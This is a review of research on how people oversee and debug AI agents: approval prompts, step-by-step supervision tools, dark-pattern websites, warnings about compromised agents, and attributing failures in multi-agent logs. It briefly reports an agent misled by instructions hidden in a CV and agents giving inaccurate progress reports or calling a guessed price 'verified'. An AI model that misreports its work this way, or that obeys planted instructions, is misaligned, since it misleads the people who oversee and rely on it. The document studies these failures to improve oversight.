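The researchers propose that software should block what it can recognise and send people the cases it can't, stating what evidence is missing. This saves time and avoids a flood of obvious requests. But people then see only the cases with the worst evidence, so nobody should expect the experiment's approval rates to hold for them. The approach also relies on an instruction that software can check. "Summary totals only" is fairly easy to turn into a rule, but "don't send anything embarrassing" is not.

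### Acting at every step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, a Microsoft Excel add-in that gives people more options than the usual choice to allow or refuse. It is designed to pause whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause the user sees what the agent did and why, with the formula and the cells it uses. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or continue. If a correction affects later steps, Pista makes a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can compare them. Before the run it also offers an editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values.

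If one formula fills 500 spreadsheet cells, showing the formula gives the user a single thing to check. Highlighting every changed cell gives them 500 things to look at and doesn't show the logic.

The researchers tested Pista on 12 graduate students and four financial analysts. Each did one task with Pista and another with a plain version of the same agent, which changed the spreadsheet in one go and summarised what it had done. The tasks were to compute prices from a lookup table and to calculate revenue from data on two sheets, and each had five requirements.

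*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment on programming with agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight that are useful for sorting the results. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to find evidence beyond the agent's first output, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. Participants complete tasks with no defect, a blatant one or a silent one, so that an impression of careful checking isn't mistaken for success.

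Pista did best on perceived oversight. People said that they could identify the agent's changes more easily, understood them better and felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Their behaviour changed too. Fifteen used the branches and ten used the explanations of steps, although only six used the display of formulas. Their prompts were also less than half as long, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. (The paper gives two averages for the number of prompts with Pista, 3.18 and 2.19, but both are below the plain agent's 4.00.)

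Pista's effect on the work itself was much smaller. People met 53 per cent of the requirements with Pista and 50 per cent with the plain agent. They identified an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it. Scores varied so much among the 16 people that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points in success, in either direction.

People did understand the agent's work better with Pista, as measured by their explanations of what it had done and why. The researchers scored these explanations by counting each mention of a step, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific cell. The scores were 4.38 with Pista and 2.94 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). But people who have just clicked through every step have more steps to mention, and a longer explanation doesn't necessarily mean that they can judge the agent's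 work better.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part in a run lets people catch errors they would miss in post-hoc review. Several participants said this, and one reported that a result would have been zero if they had not gone back to an item Pista had flagged, but these are guesses about what they would otherwise have missed. The experiment had no group that reviewed the same steps and formulas after the run. Pista's users took part more and also saw more, so either difference could explain the gains.

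The trust that Pista created may even lead users to check its work less carefully. One participant trusted it enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and thought this would matter in real use. Another went ahead because the steps matched what they had intended to do. Participants in the Magentic-UI study accepted wrong results for the same reason.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

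Many products offer a looser kind of supervision, in which the agent works on one side of the screen, describes its actions on the other, and leaves it to the user to step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how well this protects people from dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a website might tick a box in advance that shares the customer's data, or quietly add an item to the shopping cart.

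The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and supervised recorded runs of OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. Participants could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement, but they could not take control of the browser. Using recordings gave everyone the same agent behaviour and removed the waiting, but it also prevented participants from doing most of what a live supervisor could do.

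People avoided more of the dark patterns when they supervised the agent. The researchers say people were less likely to fall for them in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that the avoidance rate rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100 per cent in four and fell in two. The unweighted average across the tasks rose from 72 to 85 per cent.

Much of that credit belongs to Operator. When the researchers had run it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervisor's judgement mattered most on those five.

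| Dark pattern on which Operator asked the user | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to share personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The supervisors did better than people working alone on four of the five, but averaged only 54 per cent. Each figure comes from about ten people, so the individual rows are unreliable. Still, stopping at the right moment solves only part of the problem if the person the agent asks thinks compulsory registration is normal.

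Supervisors often avoided a trap without recognising it. Many ended a task because the agent did something that looked careless, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This policy is reasonable and worked on these sites, but on ordinary sites it would end many harmless tasks.

The researchers also describe attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors look only at what the agent has chosen and miss the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and noticed only on returning to the site that they might be too small. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the two halves of the screen and often missed actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

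These interviews are better evidence of tunnelling than the survey. In the survey, supervisors said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for people working alone, and a gap that small could be chance. Differences in memory, rather than tunnelling, could also explain it. If the agent ignores a false claim that only two items are left, its supervisor has less reason to remember the claim than someone who had to decide whether to believe it.

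The interviews suggest that overseers need to see the agent's other options, but traces and live views both show only what it selected. One participant wanted to see the top three choices before deciding. In the aquarium run, the agent would pause when it found that the child's price was missing and let the family choose between an estimate, a phone call to the aquarium and a different source.

### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

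Tang and colleagues asked participants to watch the agent, though without telling them that the study was about dark patterns. Most people who use an agent at work are concentrating on the work rather than on the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in that position notice when an agent misleads them because someone has tampered with its sources, memory or tools. In one scenario, an agent that screens job applicants ranks them wrongly because of something hidden in a CV.

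The 303 participants, recruited through Prolific, each completed three tasks with these agents, such as choosing a candidate or answering email. One group saw a notice about possible risks at the start. Another saw a small reminder beside every response. In a third group, a dialog box interrupted the work whenever the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

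| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

Even with a well-timed alert, three-quarters of participants did not report anything unusual. Only 2.7 per cent correctly described how the agent had been misled. Before the tasks, about 75 per cent had felt confident that they could recognise problems with AI.

The order of the three warnings is plausible, but the size of the differences is hard to judge. The paper's description of the method gives groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while its table of results gives 183, 60 and 60. Every task also involved a compromised agent, so we can't tell how many people would have called an honest agent's work "questionable". Some of the apparent benefit of the alerts could therefore be general suspicion, since a dialog box about suspicious output is itself something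 unusual to report.

Li and colleagues also report that technical professionals noticed less than other people did, which they call the expert's paradox. The gaps were only three or four points with each warning, in groups of 21 to 114 people, so chance could easily produce them. The study better supports the more modest claim that technical experience didn't protect people.

The volunteers who tested the ledger refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests with only a bare prompt, compared with 8.6 per cent in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but the gap is probably mainly because the volunteers only had to judge requests, while Li's participants had a candidate to choose. One of Li's participants noticed no risk alerts, being "more focused on solving problems". If so, the rates in the ledger experiment are closer to the best that reviewers can do than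 to what a busy user would manage, and the hours per prevented approval are an underestimate.

### Fewer bad moments or better responses to them

An overseer can fail because the agent does something harmful that better supervision would have prevented, or because the overseer sees the harmful action coming and doesn't stop it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two failures. The team, which shares many members with Tang's, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person had to be involved.

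Strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents attempted fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones agents still attempted. Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences were in trust, which depended on the situation.

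Reviewing a plan can prevent errors that nobody would catch later. If the family sees the line "assume non-resident prices" before the run, they can change it in a few seconds, but once the agent is reading ticket pages, the assumption is one detail among hundreds. A plan offers little protection against a vendor's note that the agent hasn't opened yet. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a flawless plan and the agent could still have made report.csv.

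Interviews in the same study suggest that having the controls was not enough to make people use them. They also had to recognise, during the run, that a moment called for their judgement. The ledger helps with this by showing the consequence above the buttons, and Operator by stopping to ask, but both depend on software to identify the moment correctly. When the software fails to do so, the overseer has only the moving screen to go on, and the people watching Tang's recordings mostly accepted whatever the agent did next.

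## Annotated failure logs: finding which agent and which step went wrong

Once someone knows that a run has failed, the next task is failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step to repair. The most obvious error in the log is often a poor guide to both.

### A crash that changed nothing

Suppose the family had given the aquarium question to a team of three agents: a coordinator that assigns the work, a browser agent and a coding agent. The log might read as follows.

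1. The coordinator asks the browser agent for the ticket and pass prices.
2. The browser agent opens a travel blog that lists last year's prices.
3. The browser agent reports the blog's prices to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator asks the coding agent to work out the saving.
5. The coding agent's script crashes with an error message.
6. The coding agent repairs the script and returns a total.
7. The coordinator gives the family the total, which is wrong.

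The browser agent is responsible for the wrong total, and step 2 is the decisive step, because the total would have been right if the agent had opened the aquarium's own price page then. In the log, step 2 looks like any other page visit. The crash in step 5 is the only line that looks like an error, but the family would have received the same wrong total if the script had run the first time.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this problem downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In a real log they use as an illustration, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spend the later steps on failed attempts to recover, which look much worse than the click.

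Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made this reasoning into a definition. (They are not the team that built HANSEL.) They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later ones accordingly, and call the new run τ(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

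Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the definition uses the earliest. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed logs for which a person or program names the responsible agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which they name the decisive step.

The definition is inexact because the decisive mistake depends on how the later steps change after a correction. If correcting one mistake also repairs every later one, the first mistake in a run always counts as decisive, even if the agents soon recovered from it. If the later steps merely carry on from the corrected one, a run with two independent fatal errors has no decisive step, because repairing either error leaves the other in place. In practice, annotators have to judge which mistakes were serious enough to make the run fail.

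### Half an hour of expert time per log

To test whether software could do this work, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. One of them, Microsoft's Magentic-One, is a carefully designed team of five agents that can browse the web, read files and write code. It produced 58 of the logs, some as long as 130 steps. A program assembled the other systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. All the runs were attempts to answer questions from two standard tests of AI assistants.

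Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, the expert named the responsible agent and the decisive step, gave a reason, and said whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and each checked another's labels. The work was slow because the log alone was often not enough. If a browser agent had failed to find a fact, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether it was there.

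The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per log. At that rate, a developer with 100 failed runs a week would need about 45 hours to label them. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and some disagreement remained after they voted on one another's doubtful cases. Each log went to a single expert at first, so the process could not measure how often experts working separately would choose the same step.

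### Programs that read the same logs

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the decisive errors. They gave it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. On average, it identified the agent responsible at most 53.5 per cent of the time, when it read the whole log, and the step at most 14.2 per cent of the time, when it went step by step. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21 per cent of the time and the step about 12 per cent. On logs of more than 90 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

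Those figures are now out of date. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on what appears to be about half of the same dataset. In the table below, the GPT-4o rows are averages of the runs in which the model had access to the correct answer to the original question and those in which it didn't.

| Reader | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
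|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The percentages for the newer models are consistent with 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8 therefore named the right step in 11 of the long logs and Opus 5 in 10, a difference too small to rank them. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck, but Who&When has been public since that year, so the newer models may have been trained on some of its labels. With direct prompting, none of the small open-weight models found the step in more than 3 of the 28 long logs, although Zheng and colleagues write that the commercial models only modestly outperform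 them in that comparison. Other methods in the same paper raised the best result for a small model to 8.

Other researchers have built specialised methods. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues score each step by how much a model's internal representation of it differs from that of ordinary steps. They then pass suspicion backwards with the rule

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Sᵢ is the step's own score, Bᵢ is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by how much each depends on step i, and γ sets how much the later steps count. A wrong click thus inherits some of the suspicion that falls on the failed recoveries. With a small open-weight model, this found the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs and 34.5 per cent of the long ones, without any step labels to learn from, although the researchers used some labelled logs to tune the settings.

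These methods are hard to rank because results depend on who runs the comparison. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports beating methods that prompt a language model, with 79 per cent less computing time than the fastest of them. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran StepFinder, it found the faulty step in only 16 per cent of short logs and 13 per cent of long ones, far behind the best prompting method. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step-level accuracy on both kinds of log, but its method is still markedly less accurate at finding the faulty step than the faulty agent.

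A program that misses the faulty step by one or two can still save a developer most of the reading. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o came within five steps of the fault 43 per cent of the time when it read a whole long log. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that many predictions on the long logs were more than 30 steps out. A developer who starts reading that far from the fault may do worse than one who starts at the beginning.

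The labels may also make some programs look better than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound. If the labels tend to fall near the start of a run, a program that always names the third step will score well without reading the log. The remedy is to report how far a method beats a guess based on position alone.

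Zheng and colleagues found that small models contain more information about a failure than their written answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside a model as it read each log. With one small model, the classifier picked the right step in 48 per cent of the short logs, while the best result from the model's written answers was 14 per cent. However, the classifier was trained on other labelled logs from the same dataset, so it may partly have learned where in a log the labels usually fall.

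### Logs that leave out what the agents were told

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In the aquarium log, a developer can see that the browser agent opened a travel blog, but not whether its standing instructions told it to prefer official sites. The developer therefore can't tell whether the agent ignored its instructions or the instructions need changing.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed Who&When and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of its failures from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, including a single agent that repairs software. Its logs include the instructions, the messages each agent received, its tool records and the design of the whole system. The researchers removed some of this information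 to measure how much it helped a program that searches the log for the cause of a failure.

| What the program could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that full visibility brings a gain of 76 per cent for steps and 22 per cent for agents. These are relative increases, and in percentage points the gains are about equal, at 13 and 12. Still, a program that finds the step in 30 per cent of logs instead of 17 is considerably more useful. The benefit has been shown only for software, as they didn't test whether people also do better with the fuller logs, which take longer to read.

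The researchers also let a program rerun a failed run from a suspected step to see whether changing that step would make it succeed. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, about seven more logs out of 220. Rerunning comes closest to testing for a decisive error as defined, but a single rerun is weak evidence because agents rarely do the same thing twice, so the new run may succeed or fail by luck.

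TraceElephant also assigns blame differently. Suppose the aquarium team had a fourth agent that checked whether prices were current, and it approved the blog's prices. Under the rule in Who&When, the browser agent is still to blame, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. In their view the run was still recoverable until the checker approved the prices, so the checker is to blame. Which answer a developer prefers will depend on whether they want a better browser agent or a more robust team.

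Under this more explicit rule, experts who labelled the logs separately agreed fairly well. Before they discussed any uncertain cases, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

### When experts defend different causes

Someone might instead blame the aquarium team's coordinator for not asking for the official prices. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that such disagreements don't necessarily mean one side has made an error, because whether a step is wrong depends on what the reader thinks the agents should have done. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults them for writing code, while another accepts starting with code and finds the mistake elsewhere.

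They tested the idea on 289 logs from the same kinds of system as Who&When. Three specialists, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork after an interview and a trial task, worked without seeing one another's labels. The specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, rather than one decisive step, and for each gave a reason and the action the agent should have taken.

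Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. These figures imply that if one expert marked a step, there is about a 48 per cent chance that a particular colleague marked it too. That is close to the best step-level scores that programs now achieve on the short Who&When logs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a program that matches a single label half the time may not be able to improve much before disagreement over the labels limits its score.

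The disagreement doesn't prove that every cause was defensible. An expert may overlook a mistake or have a lower threshold for marking one, and either would leave many steps with a single mark. The written reasons can help tell these cases apart, because experts who overlooked a mistake should accept the reason when they read it. The better agreement in TraceElephant also suggests that a stricter rule can settle some disputes, though partly by fixing in advance who is blamed.

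According to In and colleagues, earlier programs did poorly largely because they were scored against one label. When the researchers asked models the same question several times, the answers covered steps that different experts had marked. This criticism of the scoring is fair, but it can't be the whole explanation, because newer models have done much better against the original labels. That would be impossible if those labels were mostly arbitrary.

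For developers, the most practical part of the proposal is ranking the steps by how many experts marked them. A step that all three marked is the one to repair first, while a step that only one marked may call for a discussion about how the agents should work. A program that answers the same question several times could produce a similar ranking at a much lower cost than three experts.

### Developers with a layered log

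We learn little from expert labels about how a developer with limited time would find a fault, or how a display could help. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, first interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. Before looking for a fault, the developers tried to work out what had happened in the run overall, often by taking notes on a long log. They then struggled to connect related steps that were far apart. One pointed out that a single failed action may not matter, because a later action can make up for it.

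DiLLS arranges the log in three layers. The top layer is a table of the plans the agents tried, with each planned action marked as completed, failed or not started. Opening an action shows the operations the agents carried out for it, and opening an operation shows the raw log. The layers come from activity theory, an account of human behaviour in which organising a volunteer event is an activity, arranging the volunteers is an action, and sending an email is an operation.

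The DiLLS study had 12 participants who had developed multi-agent systems. Most were researchers, and their average age was 24. Each participant had 20 minutes to examine one failed run of Magentic-One with DiLLS and 20 minutes to examine another with a chronological log. They knew that the answers were wrong, so the study tested how they diagnosed failures, not whether they would notice them. The research team later sorted the reported failures into four types, such as bad planning and skipped actions.

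| | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failure types that all three readers of a run reported | 20% | 58% |
| Failure types that only one reader reported | 50% | 17% |

If everyone used the full 20 minutes, participants reported a failure about every five and a half minutes with DiLLS and every nine minutes with the log. The differences in the number of failures and in confidence ratings were both larger than chance would easily explain. Participants also reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX with DiLLS, though Sheng and colleagues give those scores only in a chart.

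However, no expert had labelled the runs in advance, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. The researchers asked participants to support each failure with evidence, which probably discouraged wild guesses. But a display that marks certain actions as failed will lead people to report more failures, and to report the same ones. The researchers also measured agreement by type of failure, so two people who found different planning mistakes in the same run would count as agreeing. There were only four types, so people who reported more failures would overlap more often anyway. The rise in confidence is just as hard to interpret, as it was with the Magentic-UI checklist.

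DiLLS's clearest contribution was making skipped actions visible. Earlier experiments showed that people rarely notice when something is missing from a record. DiLLS lists every planned action in a table, so a skipped one appears as a row marked "not started". One developer had not realised that agents could skip a task until they saw a skipped one in the table.

One weakness of the upper layers is that the software fills them in partly by asking the agents to assess their own progress. In one run, the agents reported progress after revising their plan, although they had only found the same web address as before. The participant reading that run became suspicious and checked the details. She concluded that the agents weren't considering earlier plans when judging their progress, and she suggested a fix. The false report helped her find the problem because she had a reason to doubt the summary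 and the raw log was one click away. A less curious reader might have taken the report as evidence that the plan was working.

### A flowchart with a built-in judge

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *XAgen*, wanted to help people who use multi-agent systems but aren't AI specialists. They interviewed 12 practitioners at their company, two of whom had little technical expertise. One participant complained of waiting ten minutes to check a fix, and another asked which of three agents should get credit for a result. A developer described adding instructions to the code by hand because the logs left out information the developer needed, so incomplete logs are a problem in practice as well as in benchmarks.

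XAgen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model judges the output of each task against the task's goal. A ring around each part of the chart shows how well that part has done in the past. Users can read the model's reasons, add their own comments, change an agent's instructions and run the work again.

Eight people from the same company tried XAgen, and half of them described their experience of developing AI systems as extensive. In 20-minute sessions, they compared it with raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial tool for monitoring agents. They used two sets of agents that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a web page and one for writing part of an academic paper. The participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best of its features.

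These ratings are the only quantitative results. The researchers didn't count the failures people found, time how long they took or score their corrections, though they plan to measure time and accuracy in future. The study shows that people liked the display, but not whether they attributed failures more accurately.

Three participants said the model's judgements helped them find the agent responsible, and some copied its reasons straight into the agents' new instructions. One found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying the reasons is efficient when the model is right, but when it identifies the wrong agent, the user will rewrite the instructions of an agent that was working properly. Wang and colleagues had not yet measured how often their model was right. The results on Who&When suggest that the error rate could be substantial, although judging one output against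 a stated goal should be easier than finding the decisive step in a long log.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers test a suspected cause by going back to an earlier message, editing it and continuing the run from there. For example, a developer who suspects the travel blog can replace its prices with the official ones and see whether the total comes out right. This lets developers actually make the change that is only imagined in the definition of a decisive error. In a study with 14 participants, the researchers found that being able to reset messages was important for debugging.

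Other studies of displays for developers have mostly found lower workloads. *Atlas* (2026) reports that 13 of 14 participants found its interface for long runs less demanding than the baseline, and the median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Three participants still preferred the baseline for keeping track of where they were, because the added structure gave them more places to get lost. In *AgentStepper* (2026), developers who used an interactive debugger reported a lower workload than a control group on all three tasks. Some of the largest differences were in how successful they felt.

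### People who don't build agents

Most of these participants could read a technical log. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared ten software developers with ten people from product management, design and data annotation. Both groups examined failed runs of a programming agent using the raw trace, the trace with a chatbot's explanation, or a structured report with a diagram, a stated cause and suggested fixes.

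| | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: time | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Others: cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: time | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |

People without technical training plausibly get little from a raw trace, but the exact figures deserve caution. Each person saw only one failure with each display, so a group of ten could not have averaged 42 per cent unless Joshi gave partial marks. The paper also reports planning failures as 1 of 32 in one place and as 43.8 per cent of the total in another.

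The report also states the cause, so a reader could score well by repeating it. The software classified 26 of the 32 failures correctly. For the other six, a report would give the wrong cause with the same kind of diagram and recommended repair. People without a technical background rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 7 with the report and 2.1 with the raw trace. Their low confidence with the raw trace at least gave them a reason to ask a developer for help.

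## Transcripts in which several agents speak

A raw trace from a team of agents is usually a transcript in which named speakers take turns. Many agent teams work by sending one another messages, which the software already stores, so to produce this display a developer only has to print each message with its sender's name.

Nobody has to write a summary either, so the transcript is bound to include the guessed ticket price from the aquarium run. It also keeps the messages in order and shows who sent each one, which a developer needs to trace a failure to its source. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems at a large technology company. One of them called the interactions between agents "really important to figure out why something happened".

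Readers also know the format from group chats. In *Different but Equal*, Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018) tested a chat modelled on WhatsApp in which four financial-advice programs, each with its own name and colour, answered questions. Nobody told the participants how many programs there were, but all 16 people in a laboratory session worked it out.

### A guess that became a verified price

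Suppose the aquarium team has a coordinator, a researcher that opens websites, and a checker. Their transcript might contain these ten messages, in which the prices are invented.

1. The coordinator repeats the family's request and asks the researcher for day-ticket prices.
2. The researcher reports that adults pay $40 and toddlers go free, and that the page has no price for a five-year-old.
3. The coordinator asks the researcher to suggest a price for the five-year-old.
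4. The researcher suggests $30, which is three-quarters of the adult price.
5. The coordinator asks the researcher for the price of annual passes.
6. The researcher reports that passes for the whole family cost $290.
7. The coordinator lists all the prices and asks the checker to verify the saving over four visits.
8. The checker repeats the prices and confirms that day tickets would cost $440, so the passes save $150.
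9. The researcher agrees that $150 is correct.
10. The coordinator tells the family that the passes save $150 and that the team has verified the figure.

To judge the answer, a reader has to remember six things from earlier messages: the adult price, the lack of a child's price, the $30 estimate, the pass price, the fact that the checker got its prices from the coordinator, and the fact that the agent agreeing in message 9 had supplied them. Only message 4 makes clear that the $30 is an estimate. In messages 7 and 8 it is one price among several, and by message 10 the team has "verified" a total that depends on it.

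An overview with expandable detail could cover the same run in three lines.

| Line on screen | Messages that a click opens |
|---|---|
| The passes save $150 ($440 for day tickets, $290 for passes). | 2, 6 and 8 |
| The child's price of $30 is an estimate. Each dollar of error changes the saving by $4. | 2, 3 and 4 |
| The checker checked the arithmetic but did not look up any prices. | 7 and 8 |

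The reader now has to keep only the estimate in mind, and its effect on the answer is on the same line. The family can phone the aquarium and ask about a single number.

This comparison favors the overview, because its writer knew where the weak point was. If the coordinator had written it, the three lines might have given the saving, the price of the passes and a statement that the team had verified everything. That overview would be worse than the transcript, where a patient reader can still find message 4.

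### More speakers and more to read

Each handoff between agents needs at least a request and a report, so the four handoffs in the example account for eight of its ten messages. Debates grow faster, because a round in which each of n agents speaks once adds n messages, and a reader who wants to know who disagrees with whom has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Going from three agents to six doubles the messages per round but raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15. After an incident involving hundreds of agents, the log may be too long for anyone to read in full.

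Much of the extra text is repetition. An agent often has only the information that the others have sent it, so each request has to restate the background. Agents with similar jobs also give similar answers. When a user of the financial-advice chat asked what 5,000 reais would be worth after two years, three programs replied with almost the same sentence. Two gave a range of 5,700 to 5,800 reais, and the third gave 5,500 to 5,600. One line could have given all three answers. Repetition can also mislead. The aquarium team states the child's ticket price three times but calls it an estimate only once.

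As a transcript grows, more text separates causes from their effects. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, asked eight clinicians to try a system in which several agents, each playing a different medical specialist, debate the diagnosis of a patient with a rare disease. All eight found it hard to tell what each agent had concluded, how its conclusion had changed and which evidence supported it. One couldn't connect the evidence to a diagnosis "unless I reconstruct the reasoning myself". Another said that by the time they noticed an agent misreading a test, the agent had already made several more suggestions.

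### Agreement without independent evidence

Seven of the eight clinicians wanted to know where the agents disagreed, since that is where a diagnosis is most uncertain. In a real meeting a dissenting doctor interrupts, but in the transcript the opposing views were in neighbouring paragraphs that looked alike. The clinicians also wanted to see agreement, because it made them more confident. How much confidence agreement justifies depends on where the agents got their information.

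Suppose three agents judge whether annual passes are cheaper than day tickets, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If they work independently, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent, so when they agree they are right about 98 per cent of the time (51.2 / 52). If all three rely on the same travel blog, they always agree but are still right only 80 per cent of the time. The last few messages of the transcript could look identical in both cases.

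People seem to be poor at allowing for this. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same in each case, but people who heard them from several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' opinion. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position. Both issues were matters of opinion, so there may have been no errors for people to find.

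Similar effects appear when there is a right answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with advice from two AI systems. Overall, the teams abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one from the AI in 1.7 per cent of possible cases. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, they did so in more than 10 per cent. However, the teams also adopted a correct answer more often when both systems gave it (82 per cent) than when the systems disagreed (45 per cent). Agreement between systems can therefore be a useful signal, especially if the systems differ enough to make different mistakes.

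Agreement among sources is much less useful when the sources are parts of one system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw an AI's advice broken down by the type of data behind it. They relied on the AI more when the parts agreed, although agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

Debates between agents may be particularly persuasive because the reader watches the agents come to agree. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared agents that held a majority view with agents that converged gradually, and suggests that people can see gradual convergence as growing evidence even when no new information has appeared. Designers can counter this by leaving some dissent visible. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a single dissenting opinion partly relieved the pressure to follow a panel of AI advisers. But disagreement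 within the panel did not reliably make people's decisions more accurate, and on some tasks people did better when the panel was unanimous.

### Names that suggest a division of labour

The checker in the aquarium team did exactly what the coordinator asked, but it checked only part of the answer. A reader who trusts its name may think the whole answer was checked, and so has no reason to find out which part was.

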